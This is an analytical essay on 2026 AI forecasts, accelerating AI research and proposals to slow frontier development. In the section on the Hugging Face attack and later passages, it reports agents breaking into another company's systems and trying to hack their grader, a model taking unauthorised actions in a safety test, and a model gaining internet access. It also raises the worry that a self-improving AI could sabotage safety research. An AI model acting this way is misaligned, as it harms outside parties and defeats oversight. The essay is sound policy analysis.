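Most recent forecasts of AI abilities have been too slow. On 24 October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though their forecasts were slightly too fast.

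Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most, but he still underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted that models would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

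An older set of forecasts erred in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely it was that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on the other AI benchmarks in the study.

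Even people who study time horizons for a living have underestimated how fast they would grow. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The November figure of about a working week is at the top of her range, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

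Other predictions have been too fast. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon less than a third as long. Hinton's forecast was also too fast as a prediction about jobs.

The record supports predicting earlier dates for benchmark results than most experts do, but it provides much less evidence about work that is hard to check. Revenue is the exception in Todd's list, because customers pay for real use, although they may pay for help with a task that still needs a person. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according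 to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Nobody can score those forecasts yet. They may be too late, given the same groups' earlier errors, but radiology is a reason to bring them forward by less than the benchmarks would suggest.

### Which decisions depend on the date

A planner can compare how long a preparation takes with the range of plausible dates for the capability. Counting from November 2026, a month-long horizon is 7 to 14 months away on METR's tests. On real research tasks, it is 35 to 68 months away if the planner needs 80% success and progress starts from Naam's 12 minutes.

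| Lead time | Month-long horizon on METR's tests | Month-long horizon on real research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Ready in time, and can start later | Ready in time, and can start later |
| 24 months | Late even if it starts now | Ready, with 11 to 44 months to spare |
| 72 months | Late even if it starts now | Late even if it starts now |

The exact date matters little for the shortest and longest preparations. A company that can add a filter in three months can wait, as long as someone keeps measuring and the company has decided what result will make it act. A field of research that takes six years to build will be late whichever of these dates is right, so the case for starting now depends on whether the field would still be useful when it is finished.

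For the 24-month preparation, choosing the right measure matters more than choosing between doubling times of 3.6 and seven months. A government setting up a body to test AI models for hacking ability should probably plan around METR's tests, since it is easy to check whether a hack worked. Even if it starts now, it will miss the first models with that ability, but each month it saves will help with later ones. A programme to retrain office workers can rely more on the evidence from real work, which gives it more time.

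Several decisions depend only on the direction of the trend. Training people to test models, maintaining open-source software and reporting incidents are useful whether AI reaches a month-long horizon in 2027 or 2030.

The date is crucial when someone has to give up one option to pursue another. A hospital that stops training radiologists, or a donor who spends all their savings in two years, does well if AI arrives on schedule and badly if it is ten years late. Ord told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to the American companies if transformative AI is two years away, but that this could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away. He recommends that different people prepare for different dates. A hospital can do the same on a small scale by buying software that reads scans while continuing to train radiologists.

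Better data on real tasks would help with those decisions more than another point on METR's chart. OpenAI has begun to publish such data and Google has published some, but Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing similarly detailed figures. A regulator could require every leading developer to report quarterly how often its agents complete real tasks of a given length, and could have an outside evaluator check a sample. A year of those reports would show whether performance on real tasks is trailing the benchmarks by a steady margin or falling further behind.

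## Slowing AI development before AI can run its own research

In 2026 leading AI companies paused or delayed some of their training, partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research, though no AI system could yet run that research without people. The most debated decision was Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Some forecasters wanted a complete pause instead, and calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

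### AI that builds its successors

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, is a matter of degree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that for years AI companies have used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this.

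The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict a milestone it calls the superhuman AI researcher. A company that reached it would do better with AI researchers and no people than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

Waiting for a full demonstration is riskier here than with most capabilities, because the capability itself shortens the time left to respond. Suppose that, after the demonstration, people working without AI would need 24 months to develop a system that nobody could control. That time falls to 12 months if AI doubles the speed of research, and to about ten weeks if AI makes research ten times as fast. By comparison, California took 23 months to get from its first frontier AI bill to a law in force.

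The demonstration would probably also happen inside a company, on a model that outsiders had never used. An AI system able to do most of the research might be able to sabotage it. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project worries that such a system could shape the next model to serve its own aims, so safety research that relied on its help would be hard to trust.

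### How fast progress was in 2026

By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its internal repositories, according to a summary by Fudan University. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. This shows heavy use of AI, but progress may not have increased as much as the amount of code.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

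METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over eleven weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

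The main measurement, a combined index of benchmark scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

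METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's conclusion is better evidence than a company's own claim, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind it. The conclusion also concerns well-specified tasks, and benchmarks on such tasks tend to overstate what AI can do in ordinary work.

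Even a threshold chosen in advance gave the public little warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this in November. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old speed, it made about as much progress during METR's eleven-week investigation as it would previously have made in five months.

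### The revised forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

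Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several methods, including these:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

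The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. The forecasters had also recently been wrong. They calculated from METR's report that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They could not say with confidence why the forecast was wrong. It was reasonable to move the dates forward, but a precise date in 2027 has weak support if it comes from a model that failed to predict the events of 2026.

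### The attack on Hugging Face

In July a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this incident and the acceleration of AI research as his two reasons for slowing down. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

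Redwood Research, which helped investigate, thought the agents were chasing a high score and not pursuing a long-term plan. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but agents that will break into another company's systems for a score are still dangerous.

Amodei cites an attack that showed developers could not reliably control their agents, and he extrapolates the size of a future attack. He has stronger evidence than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2, but the date is still a guess.

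### From the open letter to the November delay

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to find ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* on 18 August. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, partly because Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

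Both companies used the time to tighten security and monitoring. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised decisions. Both companies paused after incidents had occurred, so they were responding to known problems more than taking precautions.

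In mid-September Amodei proposed slowing development before a worse incident occurred. His plan had three parts:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

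Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

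Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones, as Gangwar (2026) describes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen it substantially.

### Why a six-week delay postpones so little

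Lifland (2026) gives the estimate of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It is the median result of the AI Futures Project's model, and the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The figure is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop research. Its staff can keep improving existing models and looking for better training methods. The run that starts in January can use whatever they discover before then, so it may produce a better model than a run started in November would have.

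Delaying a new model sets research back further when AI does more of the research. As a simplified example, suppose the model would let researchers work 6% faster than they can with the best existing one. If it arrives 42 days late, they lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of work at their current pace. If it would instead double their speed, they would lose 42 days.

This also helps to explain why a short wait that applies to every model can do more than a longer delay to one. The AI Futures Project's model gives these median results:

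| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can still use the best AI model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. A 60-day wait would gain about four months, whereas in September Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

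In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver should stop if nobody knows where the danger begins.

The calculations do not measure everything Anthropic hoped to achieve. If its engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. The results of that work will be better evidence of the delay's value than its length will.

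Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a set of pretraining runs and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators inside the company could check this. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the AI Futures Project could both be right, since a company can lose customers by releasing a product six weeks late even if its research falls only days behind.

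### Stronger ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project has proposed several stricter rules. The simplest would temporarily stop companies from improving their models, for example by making them use all their computing power to serve customers. A looser version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training.

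For the long term, the group prefers a rule that limits the risk itself, for example to a 1% existential risk per month. Outside assessors would decide whether a company had exceeded the limit. A company that ran that risk every month for a year would create a total risk of about 11%, so even a rule that sounds strict could permit a great deal of danger. Assessors would also struggle to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 2%.

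OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, so the length of the restriction would depend on progress in safety rather than being fixed in advance.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that such a limit could create an overhang, a stock of improvements that developers have discovered but not used. When the limit ended, a company could apply these improvements all at once and quickly recover much of the lost progress. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher with further training. They still favour the limit because time gained now can be valuable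 even if progress is faster later.

### Whether a pause can come too early

Amodei argues that researchers could have done little with the extra time from a pause in 2023. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In current models, researchers can observe many of the failures they need to understand. Amodei's argument is close to Ord's point about nearsightedness, that people who start early may work on the wrong problem.

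Amodei is probably right about experiments on models. If a pause in 2023 had delayed every later model by six months, researchers would have had six more months with the weak models of 2023, but no more time between the models of 2026 and their successors. The pause would still have helped with preparations that don't require a strong model to study. Legislators would have had six more months to pass a law before Mythos Preview, and companies would have had longer to train security staff.

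The argument is also not a reason to oppose a pause in 2026, because if current models are as informative as Amodei says, extra time to study them should be especially valuable. He opposes a full stop for other reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they can't.

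The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A longer slowdown has to start earlier, so someone who agrees with Amodei can wait longer before slowing down.

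*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* takes a middle position, arguing that nobody can time a pause precisely. Stopping too early could waste the pause and prevent people from learning when the critical period will come. The paper recommends limits that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on capabilities that rises at an adjustable rate. This is sensible if officials can measure progress quickly, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 shows how uncertain such measurements might be.

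Suppose companies can take only one long pause. A pause now would lower the chance of a catastrophe by six percentage points. A pause just before AI could do all AI research would lower it by ten, because researchers would have better models to study. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of pausing in time is above 60%.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a simple pause with very little preparation, but that more preparation would make the pause work better and cost less. Even people who want to wait before pausing would benefit from preparations such as giving an agency the authority to order a pause and giving auditors the access to verify it.

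### Competition with China

Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long American companies could pause without being overtaken. The missile gap showed that preparing for a threat can provoke a rival, whereas the danger of a pause is that the rival uses the time to catch up.

A pause in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and would have fewer new methods to steal. If the American lead is nine months and Chinese progress falls to half its usual speed without that help, the lead would last 18 months. This makes a delay of a few months much easier to defend, but the AI Futures Project wants a delay of many years, so its plan needs an agreement with China.

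*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint. It notes that advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some control. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation, and he welcomed the White House's plans for an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help the two governments handle an emergency, but it would not show either whether the other was secretly training a model.

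### The benefits that a delay postpones

A delay can also cost lives if advanced AI would cure diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a probability x that everyone dies, gives a longer expected life than never launching when

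(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to about 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, but waiting for a safer system may also be possible. Suppose the risk is 20% today and a year of safety work would reduce it to 15%. Launching today gives an expected 0.80 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. At Bostrom's death rate, about 2.5% of people would die during the year of waiting, but the expected total would still rise to about 1,161 years, so waiting is better. If the year reduced the risk only from 5% to 4%, waiting would lower the expected total from 1,330 years to about 1,311, so launching immediately would be better.

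In his more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. Under many of his assumptions, developers should build the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. This supports Amodei's view that time is more useful when AI models are more informative. Bostrom also assumes that people will still be able to stop at that point, which the AI Futures Project doubts.

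The model leaves out future generations, and counting them makes extinction a much greater loss and can justify far longer delays. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm, such as pushing research into secret programmes or coming so early that people refuse to pause again when it matters.

Even on Bostrom's terms, a short delay needs only a small improvement in safety to be worthwhile. About 170,000 people die each day. If Anthropic's delay postponed superintelligence by three days, and superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, about 510,000 more people would die. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.006 percentage points. A delay of a full six weeks would have to lower it by about 0.09 points. The postponed benefits are therefore a weak objection to Anthropic's decision, though they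 are a serious objection to a pause of decades.

### Whether a company should decide

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the pace it recommends. The media scholar Dave Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to the company's ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also doubts that evaluators can restrain a company when no government requires their presence. Bank supervisors have legal power, whereas an AI evaluator may hope for a much better-paid job at the company being evaluated.

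METR's work partly answers this criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the assessment, and it published the finding that the company might already have crossed a warning threshold. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and removed much of the evidence from the public report.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the November measures, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. The rise suggests that investors did not regard the measures as very expensive, but one morning's trading is weak evidence that the company gave up little.

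*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the field and encouraging rivals to copy its safety practices. If Anthropic's speed also makes rivals go faster, those practices have to reduce risk more than the extra speed increases it. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

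Amodei does not want companies to make these decisions alone. Under his November proposals, the government could block companies from training dangerous models or using them internally, as well as from releasing them. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, mocked Amodei's approach to regulation as a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving licence offices known for long queues. Lifland expects bitter disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own projects.

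In AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that the 60-day wait should begin only when a model is available to the public, which would leave less to a company's judgment. He argues that if a company does not trust a model with customers, it should not trust the model to build its successor. This rule would give outsiders time to find problems, but it could also push companies to release a dangerous model to start the wait. A regulator could avoid that by starting the wait when independent testers get full access.
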